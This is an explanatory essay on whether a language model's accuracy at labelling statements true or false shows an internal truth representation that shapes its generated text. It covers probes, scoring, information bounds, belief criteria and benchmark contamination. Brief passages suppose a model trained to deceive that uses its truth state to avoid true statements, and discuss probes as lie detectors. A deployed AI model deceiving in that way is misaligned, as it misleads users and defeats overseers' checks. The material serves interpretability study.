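# Does classifying text as true or false show that a language model generates from a representation of truth?

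## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Such models can often tell true statements from false ones. For example, researchers have several ways of getting a model, or a classifier built on it, to label "The city of Paris is in France" true and "The city of Paris is in Germany" false. *Truth classification* means labeling a statement true or false, by any method. Some readers of the research infer from good truth classification that the model has an internal representation of truth, and that it uses that representation to generate its own text. An experiment can support one of these two inferences without testing the other.

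### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the vector at each position (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly analyses Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

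Information flows only forward through the text, so the hidden state at "France" can reflect the whole sentence about Paris, but the one at "city" cannot reflect any later tokens. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last token to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. After "The city of Paris is in", a good model gives "France" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

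Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in a passage, without using truth labels. Later training usually adjusts the parameters again, towards answers that people rate highly.

### Three ways to classify one sentence

In the prompted set-up, a researcher asks the model whether the sentence is correct. Poulis and colleagues ask "Is the following correct?", give the sentence about Paris, and end the prompt with "Answer:". The label is the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose answers to questions and then judge them in this way. They use P(True) for the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct.

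A good score here is the model's success, but it also depends, sometimes heavily, on the prompt and the rule for reading off the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet the gap between its logits for YES and NO tended to be wider for the valid conclusions. When the researchers moved the cut-off between the two answers, using a single number fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. The task tested logical validity rather than factual truth, but the same problem can arise with a question about Paris, where a model's written answers may fail to separate true statements from false ones even though its output scores would.

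In the fine-tuned set-up, a researcher adds a small classifier to the end of the model and trains the two together on labelled statements. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes this arrangement for BERT, an older Google model, with the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". If the labels are "true" and "false" instead, the combined system learns to output "true" for the sentence about Paris. This success is evidence about the tuned system, because training has changed the model's parameters, and the hidden states that support the label afterwards may have had no counterpart in the original model. The tuned system also outputs a label rather than prose, so it provides indirect evidence of how the original model writes.

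The labels used in training determine what such a system predicts. Kadavath and colleagues trained an added output of this kind to predict instead whether the model would answer a given question correctly. For "Which country is Paris in?", the output is a number called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", that estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly. P(IK) does not rate a statement as true or false, because the model has been given only a question and has not yet answered it.

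In the probe set-up, the model only processes the bare sentence, and nobody asks it anything. A researcher records the hidden state at the final token, in some chosen layer, and does the same for many other labelled statements. The model's parameters stay fixed. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict the label from the recorded hidden states alone, without access to the words. Most truth probes are linear. The one that Poulis and colleagues use computes

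p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over the training statements, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the vector w, the *truth direction*: the further a hidden state lies along it, the more confidently the probe outputs "true".

A probe's success shows only that the model's hidden states contain information from which a simple function can produce the label. Such information is *decodable*, whether or not the model uses it. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that later work has exposed methodological limits in probing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* describes one of them, which is that the probe may simply have learned the task, so the researcher may not have interpreted the representation. This is why researchers tend to prefer linear probes. According to a LessWrong post, *linear vs non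 linear probes for interpretability*, a positive result from a more expressive probe is weaker evidence about the model and stronger evidence about the probe. A linear probe reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it too has been fitted to labels that the model never received.

### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, depends on where the cut-off sits. Some probing papers therefore report the AUROC (or AUC), which uses only the order of the scores:

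AUROC = P(score of a random true statement > score of a random false one),

with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5, and 1 means that every true statement scores above every false one. The small model of Villuri and colleagues shows how far apart the measures can lie. Its written answers, all of them YES, are one long tie and have an AUROC of 0.5. The difference between its logits reaches 0.887 on the same trials, and a probe on its hidden states 0.964. An AUROC also carries no information about calibration, as Kadavath and colleagues point out. A classifier is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are true. One that ranks statements perfectly may still give all of them more than 90%.

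An AUROC near 0 means that a probe ranks examples almost perfectly but in reverse order, so it does not mean that information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case with two possible answers. A researcher fits a probe on contexts in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer is always the one the task prescribes, so the data cannot determine which of the two the probe has learned. The researcher then applies the probe to contexts that call for deception, where the true answer and the prescribed answer are always opposites. The probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must therefore add up to 1. If it scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer, it scores 0.1 for truth, even if the truth can still be decoded from the same hidden states.

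### The claim in two steps

Spelled out, the claim runs:

1. From classification to representation. Because the model, or a classifier built on it, labels statements correctly, the model has an internal state that tracks whether a statement is true.
2. From representation to generation. When the model writes text, that state affects what it writes: its generation is conditioned on truth.

The word "representation" has a broader meaning in machine learning than in the philosophy of cognitive science. Harding observes that people in machine learning often call any hidden state a representation, and in that sense every model has countless representations. Philosophers of cognitive science require more. Harding gives three criteria: the hidden states carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the states can in principle misrepresent the property.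 Herrmann and Levinstein define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to compute its output. Under their definition, showing that a model represents truth requires evidence of both steps.

The claim is clearer if "representation of truth" means a state that tracks truth, and whether the model uses that state is treated as a separate question. Tracking truth is still demanding, and three of the four requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like representation apply to it. The state should be accurate. It should be coherent, giving a sentence and its negation opposite values and a paraphrase the same value. It should also be uniform across subjects, marking truth in the same way for sentences about Paris and sentences about the sizes of numbers. The fourth requirement, use, bears on whether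 the model generates text from the representation.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses an analogy to show how a state can be informative without the model using that information. Someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but they are not his opinions, and he keeps investing according to his own bad predictions. Like the forecaster, a probe can extract accurate labels from a model that acts on something else.

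### What "conditioned on" means

A model's generation is *conditioned on* a representation of truth if changing that representation, while keeping the prompt and the rest of the model the same, changes the generated text as a change in truth would require. The claim requires this causal sense. Statisticians often condition on a variable by looking only at the cases in which it has a certain value. In that sense, generation would be conditioned on truth if the model tended to write one kind of text when its truth-tracking state was high and another kind when it was low, but a third factor inside the model could produce that correlation.

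In Harding's description of the general setting, the layers up to a certain point turn an input into a hidden state, and the layers above it turn that state into an output. An experimenter can replace the hidden state with one that differs only in what it encodes about truth, then run the upper layers on the replacement. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence about Paris and then asks which language a visitor should practise. If the experimenter shifts the state for that sentence from true to false, the model should become less likely to recommend French. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, the prompt offers an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple to somebody who wants to stay dry in the rain. If shifting the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses what the state encodes about truth.

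An edit to a hidden state can fail either half of the definition. It may change more than truth, for example by altering tone or fluency, or by making the token "False" more likely whatever the question. It may also garble the output, which no change in the facts about Paris would require. The kind of output also matters. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ask a model whether a statement is true or false, alter the candidate truth state, and measure how the probabilities of the two answers change. A shift in those probabilities is evidence that the model uses the state when asked to classify. The model may use the same state when it writes an encyclopaedia entry, but showing this would take a separate test.

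For simpler properties, such as grammatical number, the required change in output is obvious. Changing the internal state for "People" from plural to singular should make the model give "is" a higher probability as the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that truth has no such fixed effect, because its effect depends on what the model is doing. For example, a system set up to inform and one set up to deceive would both use the truth about Paris, but they would write opposite sentences.

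### Truth, confidence, majority opinion and the speaker

The sentence about Paris is true, a capable model is confident of it, most texts agree with it, and even an unreliable speaker would usually get it right. A classifier could label the sentence correctly by detecting any one of these four properties. The problem is hard to avoid because researchers need statements with undisputed labels, and on those statements the four properties mostly coincide. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could detect instead of truth on such data, including being true and commonly believed, being true or asserted in textbooks, and being believed by one particular person.

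Whether a claim about the location of Paris is true depends on where Paris is, regardless of what anyone has written about it. Experiments have to use a proxy for truth. Kadavath and colleagues refer to accepted truth according to humans, while Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, refer to consistency with facts on which most domain experts agree.

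A model's confidence is a property of the model, and it can be high for a false statement. It also differs from the probability of a string of words. "Paris is a city in Texas" is true, because Texas has a smaller Paris, but few texts that begin "Paris is a city in" continue with "Texas". *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dataset called *likely*, which researchers use to separate plausibility from truth. Its labels record whether tokens in non-factual text are likely or unlikely under the model's own output distribution. A probe's output is not the model's confidence either, because training fits the probe's probabilities to the researcher's labels.

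Majority opinion is what most texts assert. Joshi and colleagues use "the classic view" for the idea that a language model generates the most frequent statement, whether it is true or false. If most texts on blood type claimed that it shapes personality, such a model would repeat the claim.

Speaker reliability is a property of the writer. Joshi and colleagues isolate it with artificial arithmetic. Each equation in their training data begins with an agent's name, and each operator has a true and a false interpretation. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true interpretation and 1 under the false one. Reliable agents use the true interpretation at least 80% of the time, and unreliable agents use it at most 20% of the time. A small model trained on these equations predicts best if it writes 5 after a reliable agent's name and 1 after an unreliable agent's name,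 although the correct result is 5 in both cases. A model could therefore write falsehoods because it has a state that marks the speaker as unreliable, even if it has no state for the truth of the equation. Joshi and colleagues suggest that large models group truthful sources into a "persona", infer it from the context, and generate text to match. In one of their tests, a probe has to predict from a question alone whether the model's answer will be truthful. The probe cannot be detecting the answer's truth value, because the model has not written the answer yet.

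### What a detector could do

Language models state falsehoods in the same confident tone as facts, and asking a model whether it told the truth only produces more text from the same model. Levinstein and Herrmann describe the hope of finding the answer in the model's internal state instead, for users from students to governments.

If truth can be decoded from a model's hidden states, a probe can serve as a fact-checker, flagging doubtful sentences even when the model doesn't use that information. Calling a flagged sentence a lie requires more, because a lie conflicts with something the speaker relies on. Likewise, editing the truth state can correct the model's text only if that state affects generation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends one and gives its reasons. The employer can't learn whether those reasons produced the recommendation by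 examining a state that played no part in producing it.

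## What high classification accuracy does and does not imply

A high score on a true-or-false test proves that a model has a truth representation only if the representation is necessary for that score, meaning that no model could get the score without one. A single model that does so, even an artificial one, is enough to refute the claim of necessity, but it doesn't show how often high-scoring models lack a truth representation in practice.

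### Truth representations and high scores

A system can score highly on a given test without representing truth. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a look-up table, a list that pairs each input with an output, can reproduce any finite function. Every test contains finitely many statements, so a table that paired each of them with its label would score 100%, although it would contain nothing that tracked truth beyond the list.

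A look-up table would fail on any statement it didn't contain, and Yetman uses this weakness to argue that language models are more than look-up tables. In one experiment Yetman describes, Li and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts of the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, which memorised moves could not easily explain. However, the experiment concerned legal moves, and a classifier can generalise to new statements without tracking truth if some feature of the wording correlates with the label in both the training statements and the new ones.

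Having a truth representation isn't sufficient for high accuracy either. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a minimal counterexample. The correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's final hidden state is simply Z. From this state the model computes a score of 0 for the answer "0" and a score of Z − 2 for the answer "1". Z − 2 is always negative, so the model always answers "0" and is right only half the time, even though its hidden state completely determines the label. The small Qwen model that answered YES to every question is a less extreme case.

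A model with a good truth representation could score far below chance. Yetman imagines a driver who has an accurate map of Toronto but aligns its compass rose opposite to the real compass. Using the map reliably sends the driver the wrong way. Likewise, a model that always inverted its truth representation when answering questions would score close to 0%.

### High scores and generation

A model can condition its generation on truth without classifying accurately. For example, a model trained to deceive could use its truth state to avoid true statements. If it also lies when a researcher asks it to classify, its accuracy will be close to 0%, yet changing the state would still change its text in the way that a change in truth requires. Less unusually, a model with no training in answering questions might use a truth state to write accurate encyclopaedia entries but respond erratically to "Is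 the following correct?". Another model might have a state that tracks truth about cities and use it when writing about them, but score at chance because the test is about chemical elements.

High accuracy also doesn't show that a language model generates text from a representation of truth. Suppose a model compares a statement with stored facts when asked "Is the following correct?" but makes no such comparison when it writes an essay. It could then classify 99% of statements correctly, using an internal state that tracks truth, and still write its essays based on how often phrases occur.

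### What the model's own answer guarantees

When the model itself classifies statements with high accuracy using one-token answers, its final hidden state must carry at least as much information about the label as the answer does. The model computes the answer from that state, so the answer can depend on the statement only through it.

Information theory makes this precise. The entropy H(Z) is the average uncertainty about the label Z, measured in bits, and it equals 1 bit when true and false are equally likely. The conditional entropy H(Z | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The mutual information I(Z; X) is the difference between them, H(Z) − H(Z | X). By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, computing one quantity from another cannot add information about a third. Ravulapalli and Chadha apply it to a model that computes its candidate scores S from its final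 state R, and its answer Ẑ from those scores:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

Subtracting each term from H(Z) gives

I(Z; R) ≥ I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; Ẑ).

Now take a balanced test, half true and half false, on which the model is right 90% of the time. With only two labels, anyone who knows the model's answer and also knows whether it is wrong can work out the label. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the answer is therefore uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong. This cannot exceed the entropy of an event with probability 0.1:

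H2(0.1) = −0.1 log2 0.1 − 0.9 log2 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

At 90% accuracy, the final hidden state therefore carries at least 1 − H2(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, of information about the label. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.19 bits for 75% accuracy and 0.92 bits for 99%. The state may carry much more. In the counterexample where the model always answers "0", the state carries a full bit of information about the label even though the answer carries none.

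The bound shows that some information about the label reaches the final state, but not that the model evaluated the statement. *Conditional probing* (2021) treats a representation as a deterministic function of the input text, so by the data-processing inequality, the text carries at least as much information about the label as any hidden state computed from it. If every statement in the test has one correct label, the text carries the full bit before the model processes it.

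### A classifier that reads only "not"

Suppose a test contains 500 false statements, of which 450 include the word "not", and 500 true statements, of which 50 include it. A classifier that answers "false" when it finds this word and "true" otherwise labels 450 of the false statements and 450 of the true ones correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. Its answers carry 0.53 bits of information about the label, the minimum that the bound requires. A language model that had learned this rule would satisfy the bound with a hidden state that recorded whether one word was present.

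A second test, with the pattern reversed, can distinguish this rule from truth tracking. In this test, "not" appears in 50 of the 500 false statements and 450 of the 500 true ones. The rule classifies only 100 of the 1,000 statements correctly, or 10%, whereas a classifier that tracked truth with 90% reliability would still score about 90%. Levinstein and Herrmann found a related failure in real probes, which did much worse on negated sentences than on the originals.

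However, the rule's answers still carry 0.53 bits about the label in the reversed test, because anyone who knew about the reversal could flip every answer and be right 90% of the time. Mutual information measures how well an ideal decoder could recover the label, given full knowledge of that test's statistics. It therefore cannot distinguish a state that tracks truth from one that is merely correlated with the label, whether positively or negatively.

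### Why the bound doesn't carry over to a probe

When a separately trained probe scores 90% on new statements, the inequality still applies, but to a different state. The probe computes its label from the hidden state that it reads, perhaps in the middle of the model, so that state must carry at least 0.53 bits about the label. Harding gives a version in terms of the probe's average cross-entropy loss, which is a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the correct labels. If L is the expected loss in bits and h is the hidden state, then

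I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

Neither version applies to the model's answer or its final hidden state, because the model doesn't compute its answer from the probe's output. Later layers may discard the information that the probe reads. A model could even answer at chance while a probe in one of its middle layers scored 90%. Unlike a good probe score, a good prompted score shows that information about the label reached the output. For a fine-tuned classifier, the bound applies only to the tuned system's final state.

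Conversely, when a probe succeeds on questions that the model gets wrong, the model has not necessarily lost the information before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha's counterexample also shows this. The model always answers "0", so it errs only when the label is 1, and a probe on the hidden state classifies all of those cases correctly. But a decoder that saw only the model's two scores would do just as well, because the score for "1" is −1 when the label is 1 and −2 when it is 0. The model loses the information only when it picks the higher score.

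### How far a score should move belief

A high score can be evidence for a truth representation without proving it. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the same score would be if the model had no such representation. In Bayes' rule, written for odds, passing a test changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | model tracks truth) / P(pass | model uses a shortcut).

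In a hypothetical example, a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to track truth or to rely on a shortcut, such as looking for the word "not". A model that tracks truth would have a 95% chance of passing a classification test, and one that uses the shortcut would have an 80% chance. If the model passes, the odds that it tracks truth rise from 1 to 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, so the probability rises from 50% to only about 54%. Passing is weak evidence that the model tracks truth because a model using the shortcut would probably pass too.

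The researcher then runs a second test, with the pattern of negation reversed. A truth-tracking model passes it with probability 0.9 and a shortcut model with probability 0.1. Passing multiplies the odds by 9, to about 10.7 to 1, and raises the probability that the model tracks truth to about 91%. Failing would have reduced it to about 12%. The calculation assumes that, for either kind of model, the result of one test doesn't affect the chance of passing the other.

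Repeating the easy test is a poor substitute, because a shortcut that works on one set of statements will usually work on others built the same way. Once the model has passed one such test, passing nine more may add almost nothing, whereas ten passes would raise the probability to about 85% if the results were independent in this way.

Even a high classification score may provide no evidence that a model uses its representation of truth when it generates text. Suppose a model has such a representation and either uses it when writing or doesn't. If both kinds of model would pass the classification test with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio is 1, so passing doesn't change the odds between them.

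### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief

The philosophical criteria for representation and belief are demanding partly because accuracy alone is not enough to establish either. Herrmann and Levinstein treat their four criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) as matters of degree, so the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

Accuracy is the only one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria that a high score can meet by itself. It requires the labels read from the model's internal state to be mostly correct on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since misleading training data could give a model beliefs that were reasonable but false. They decided against it because it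 is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. One drawback is that a model that used a consistent but mistaken view of the world in everything it wrote would do badly on accuracy.

A coherent state should give a sentence and its negation opposite values, and its probabilities should follow the usual axioms. The method of reading the state should also work on logical combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A perfect score on a test that included negations would guarantee consistency between those sentences, but a classifier with 90% accuracy could still contradict itself. If 1,000 sentences form 500 pairs of a statement and its negation, the 100 errors could fall in 100 different pairs, and the classifier would contradict itself in 20% of the pairs. A classifier that got every sentence wrong would still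 be consistent about negation. Researchers can check consistency without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

A probe can have a high overall score without working uniformly across subjects. For example, a probe that is always right on four subjects and at chance on a fifth averages 90% if the subjects are of equal size. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic criterion. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to find and read them. A lack of uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against truth tracking than inaccuracy on simple facts.

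The use criterion requires the model's internal state to help determine its output in the way a belief would. High accuracy cannot establish this, because the classifier's score is the same whether or not the model uses that state when it generates text.

### Harding's criteria for representation

Harding's three criteria (information, use and possible misrepresentation) apply to any property, such as grammatical number, and none of them corresponds to coherence or uniformity. Harding presents them as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and gives an experimental test for each.

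Hidden states meet the information criterion if a researcher can train a probe on them that has low loss on unseen examples, so a good classification score can satisfy it. Harding treats success on unseen examples as a sign that the correlation is more than a coincidence, but the "not" rule also succeeds on unseen statements if they follow the same pattern as the training statements. Hidden states can therefore meet the criterion even if the probe would fail as soon as the pattern changed.

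To test for use, an experimenter reduces the information about the property in the hidden state, leaves other information roughly as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In one of Harding's examples, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing information about grammatical number moves both to 50%, that is evidence of use. A switch to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% isn't, because the model still predicts a singular verb.

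An experimenter can test for misrepresentation by correcting the model's internal state and checking whether the output improves. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its state marks "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the state to mark the word as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. An error rate alone cannot show misrepresentation, because a wrong answer may also come from a state with no information about the property, or from a correct state that the model uses incorrectly.

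Herrmann and Levinstein treat their accuracy criterion as corresponding to Harding's information criterion. They consider a misrepresentation criterion redundant for truth, because any state that represents truth could assign a sentence the wrong value. Accuracy and information correspond only approximately. In the test with the reversed pattern, the "not" rule is 10% accurate, but its answers still carry 0.53 bits of information.

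### Objections to the criteria

Yetman raises three objections, two to Harding and one to Herrmann and Levinstein. One objection, to the misrepresentation criterion, is that errors in a representation need not explain any failure. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with a map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways as with a perfect map. A representation and its errors explain success or failure only together with the procedure that uses the representation, so Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the account.

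Yetman also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This is a fair point about representation in general, but Harding's narrower definition suits the question of truth and generation. Under that definition, showing that a model uses a state to classify text doesn't establish that it uses the same state to write, which is the point in dispute.

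Yetman considers Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion too imprecise and proposes four conditions instead: (1) the state carries information about a feature; (2) the system can exploit that information; (3) exploiting it enables behaviour related to the feature that survives small changes in circumstances; and (4) the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. High accuracy on one test establishes at most condition 1. Good scores on tests that vary the wording and subject would support condition 3, but showing the causal role in condition 4 would still require an intervention.

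Some theories of representation require less. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that closely ties representing to carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If that is all representation takes, language models face no special barrier to representing the world, and probes provide direct evidence that they do. But "carrying information" is difficult to define. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing is just carrying information, misrepresentation is then impossible. On a looser, statistical definition, the state that records "not" would count as carrying information about truth, and calling a state a representation would no longer support any conclusion about what the model does with a new kind of sentence.

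Language models may not be coherent enough to meet a strict version of the coherence criterion. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence and proposes measuring how far a model departs from it. Herrmann and Levinstein already allow for degrees of coherence, and they note that people aren't perfectly coherent either. But they set no threshold, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model has beliefs.

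Researchers may be able to attribute beliefs to a language model without looking inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein turn to hidden states because they consider a model's behaviour too limited a basis for identifying its beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) challenges that view by testing whether models' decisions fit together as they would if the models had beliefs. The tests include screening for kidney disease, playing the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In these settings, attributing beliefs to highly capable models helped predict what they would do, and the probabilities the models stated were relatively good measures of those beliefs. Unlike a true-or-false classification score, this evidence connects what a model reports with what it chooses. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) likewise examines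 whether a model's explanation of a choice is connected to the structure of its behaviour, instead of relying on a single verbal report. However, a belief that a researcher attributes in order to predict decisions need not correspond to any one state inside the model. If it doesn't, there is no single truth state for an experimenter to change, and the model does not generate its text from one, even if attributing beliefs to it is still useful.

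## Memorised statements and leaked labels

A classifier can do well on a truth test by remembering something from training. Whether this counts against a truth representation depends on what it remembers, and people use "memorisation" for at least three things. The related term "contamination" usually means that test material has entered the training data, but *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of it.

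### Stored labels, probable statements and stored facts

A model may store a test item together with its label. Suppose the training text contains a quiz with the line "The city of Paris is in Germany. True or false? False". With enough exposure, the model assigns "False" a high probability after that question. If a researcher later tests the model on the same question, it completes a text it has seen and needs no information about Paris. If the quiz had contained a misprint, the model would have learned the wrong label just as easily.

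Statement probability requires no labels at all. Many texts place Paris in France and very few place it in Germany, so the model finds the true sentence more probable. The log-probability of a sentence with tokens u₁ to u_N is

log P(u) = Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁).

The two sentences about Paris differ only in the last word, so their log-probabilities differ only in the terms for "France" and "Germany". A classifier that called the more probable sentence true would get both right. A probe could work this way, since *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear model can recover a text's log-probability from hidden states moderately well.

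A model may also store the fact that Paris is in France and compare statements with it. Given "The city of Paris is in Germany", the model retrieves "France", which doesn't match "Germany", and marks the statement false. If the statement contains "not", the model reverses the result. Only this process computes anything like truth, because its result depends on the statement's meaning and on what the model has stored about the world. The other two depend on how often a label or a wording occurred. A model that stores facts can still be wrong, like a misinformed person, if what it stored is false.

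All three processes score perfectly on the two sentences about Paris, but their results differ on other statements. The table shows idealised cases in which only the first statement has leaked with its label and the model has stored the relevant facts correctly.

| Statement | Stored label | Statement probability | Stored fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" | right | right | right |
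| The same claim in new words | guess | usually right | right |
| "The city of Paris is not in France" | guess | often wrong | right |
| A widely repeated falsehood | guess | wrong | right |
| A truth that few texts mention | guess | often wrong | right |

### Where probability and truth come apart

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports correlations between the truth of statements and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a model from Meta, assigns them. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. For the same statements negated with "not", the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. The model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

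Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on *likely*, the dataset of plausible and implausible non-factual text. These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something relevant to truth beyond plausibility.

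A researcher can also choose test statements so that the true and false ones differ little in probability. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, using the True-False dataset. Azaria and Mitchell, who made the dataset, had produced many of its false statements by random substitution, and some were as implausible as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". For each true statement, Servedio and colleagues listed the possible false versions and calculated each one's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. They then sampled from the false versions with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true statement.

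For Llama 2-7b, a probe on the middle layer was about 83% accurate on the original dataset. On the matched statements, it was 74% accurate after training on the original data and 77% after training on matched data, so it kept most of its advantage over chance. But Servedio and colleagues also dropped any fact whose true version was not among the most probable tenth of the candidates, assuming the model didn't know it. This removed many of the rare truths on which probability and truth should differ most. A harder test used the model's own answers to trivia questions that it got right about half the time, and the probe was only about 59% accurate on these.

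Widely repeated falsehoods are harder to use as a test, because a model may have stored them as facts. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), a model gives "yes" a high probability when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, presumably because his band was called the Police, but a linear probe on its hidden states can classify that answer as false. Whether most truth probes track objective fact or accepted belief remains open, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes likely capture an overlap between the two.

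### Test items in the pre-training data

Leakage through pre-training can produce a respectable score with no ability behind it. Suppose a test has 1,000 statements, half of them true, and 600 have leaked with their labels. A classifier that is perfect on the leaked statements and guesses on the rest gets 600 + 200 = 800 right, so it scores 80%. If a researcher can identify the leaked statements, the score on the other 400 reveals the problem, because it is 50%. In general, if a share l of the items has leaked and the classifier gets all of them right, a total score of s implies an accuracy of

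(s − l) / (1 − l)

on the rest.

Leaked items are hard to identify, partly because test items can appear in the training data without their labels. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search of web text for benchmark items. Most of the matches contained both the question and the answer verbatim, but some gave the answer only in ordinary prose and others contained only the question. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) also notes that even a long overlap may not show how much the text reveals about the answer.

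A model that recites test items provides more direct evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four publicly available base models a few solved examples and a question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let them keep writing after they answered. It counted a test item as leaked only if a model wrote out the whole question, its options and its answer, none of which had been in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of questions that some truth-probing researchers turn into statements. The other three models reproduced none of it. The Baidu model also copied the misspelling "examble" from a programming benchmark.

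The researchers then recalculated each score with every leaked item marked wrong. The Baidu model's score on OpenBookQA fell from 98.60 to 14.20. The highest possible score was 14.6, because only 14.6% of the items had not visibly leaked. The model got about 97% of those items right, so the low score does not show that it knew almost nothing. Either more items had leaked than the strict matching rule could detect, or the model could have answered many of the leaked questions anyway. The recalculated score is consistent with either explanation. In the example with 1,000 statements, marking leaked items wrong would give a score of 20%, well below what guessing achieves.

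Removing exact copies of a benchmark from the training data may leave paraphrases, discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic data that still point to the answer, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026). *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier evidence that TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is contaminated. It also cites a case in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on leaked benchmarks and simple rewording was enough to evade the usual filters.

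### Training and test splits that overlap

A fine-tuned classifier or a probe can also learn labels from its own training set. Suppose a dataset contains two statements about each city, one true and one false, and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the statements to training and 20% to testing. For about 80% of the test statements, the other statement about the same city is in the training set. A classifier that remembered the label for each city and gave the opposite label at test time would score

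0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%,

without knowing where any city is. Another classifier might learn to give the same city the same label, and would then score far below chance. An overlap can therefore push a score in either direction. A similar problem arises if a statement is in the training set and its negation is in the test set, because a classifier can store the first label and reverse it when it finds "not".

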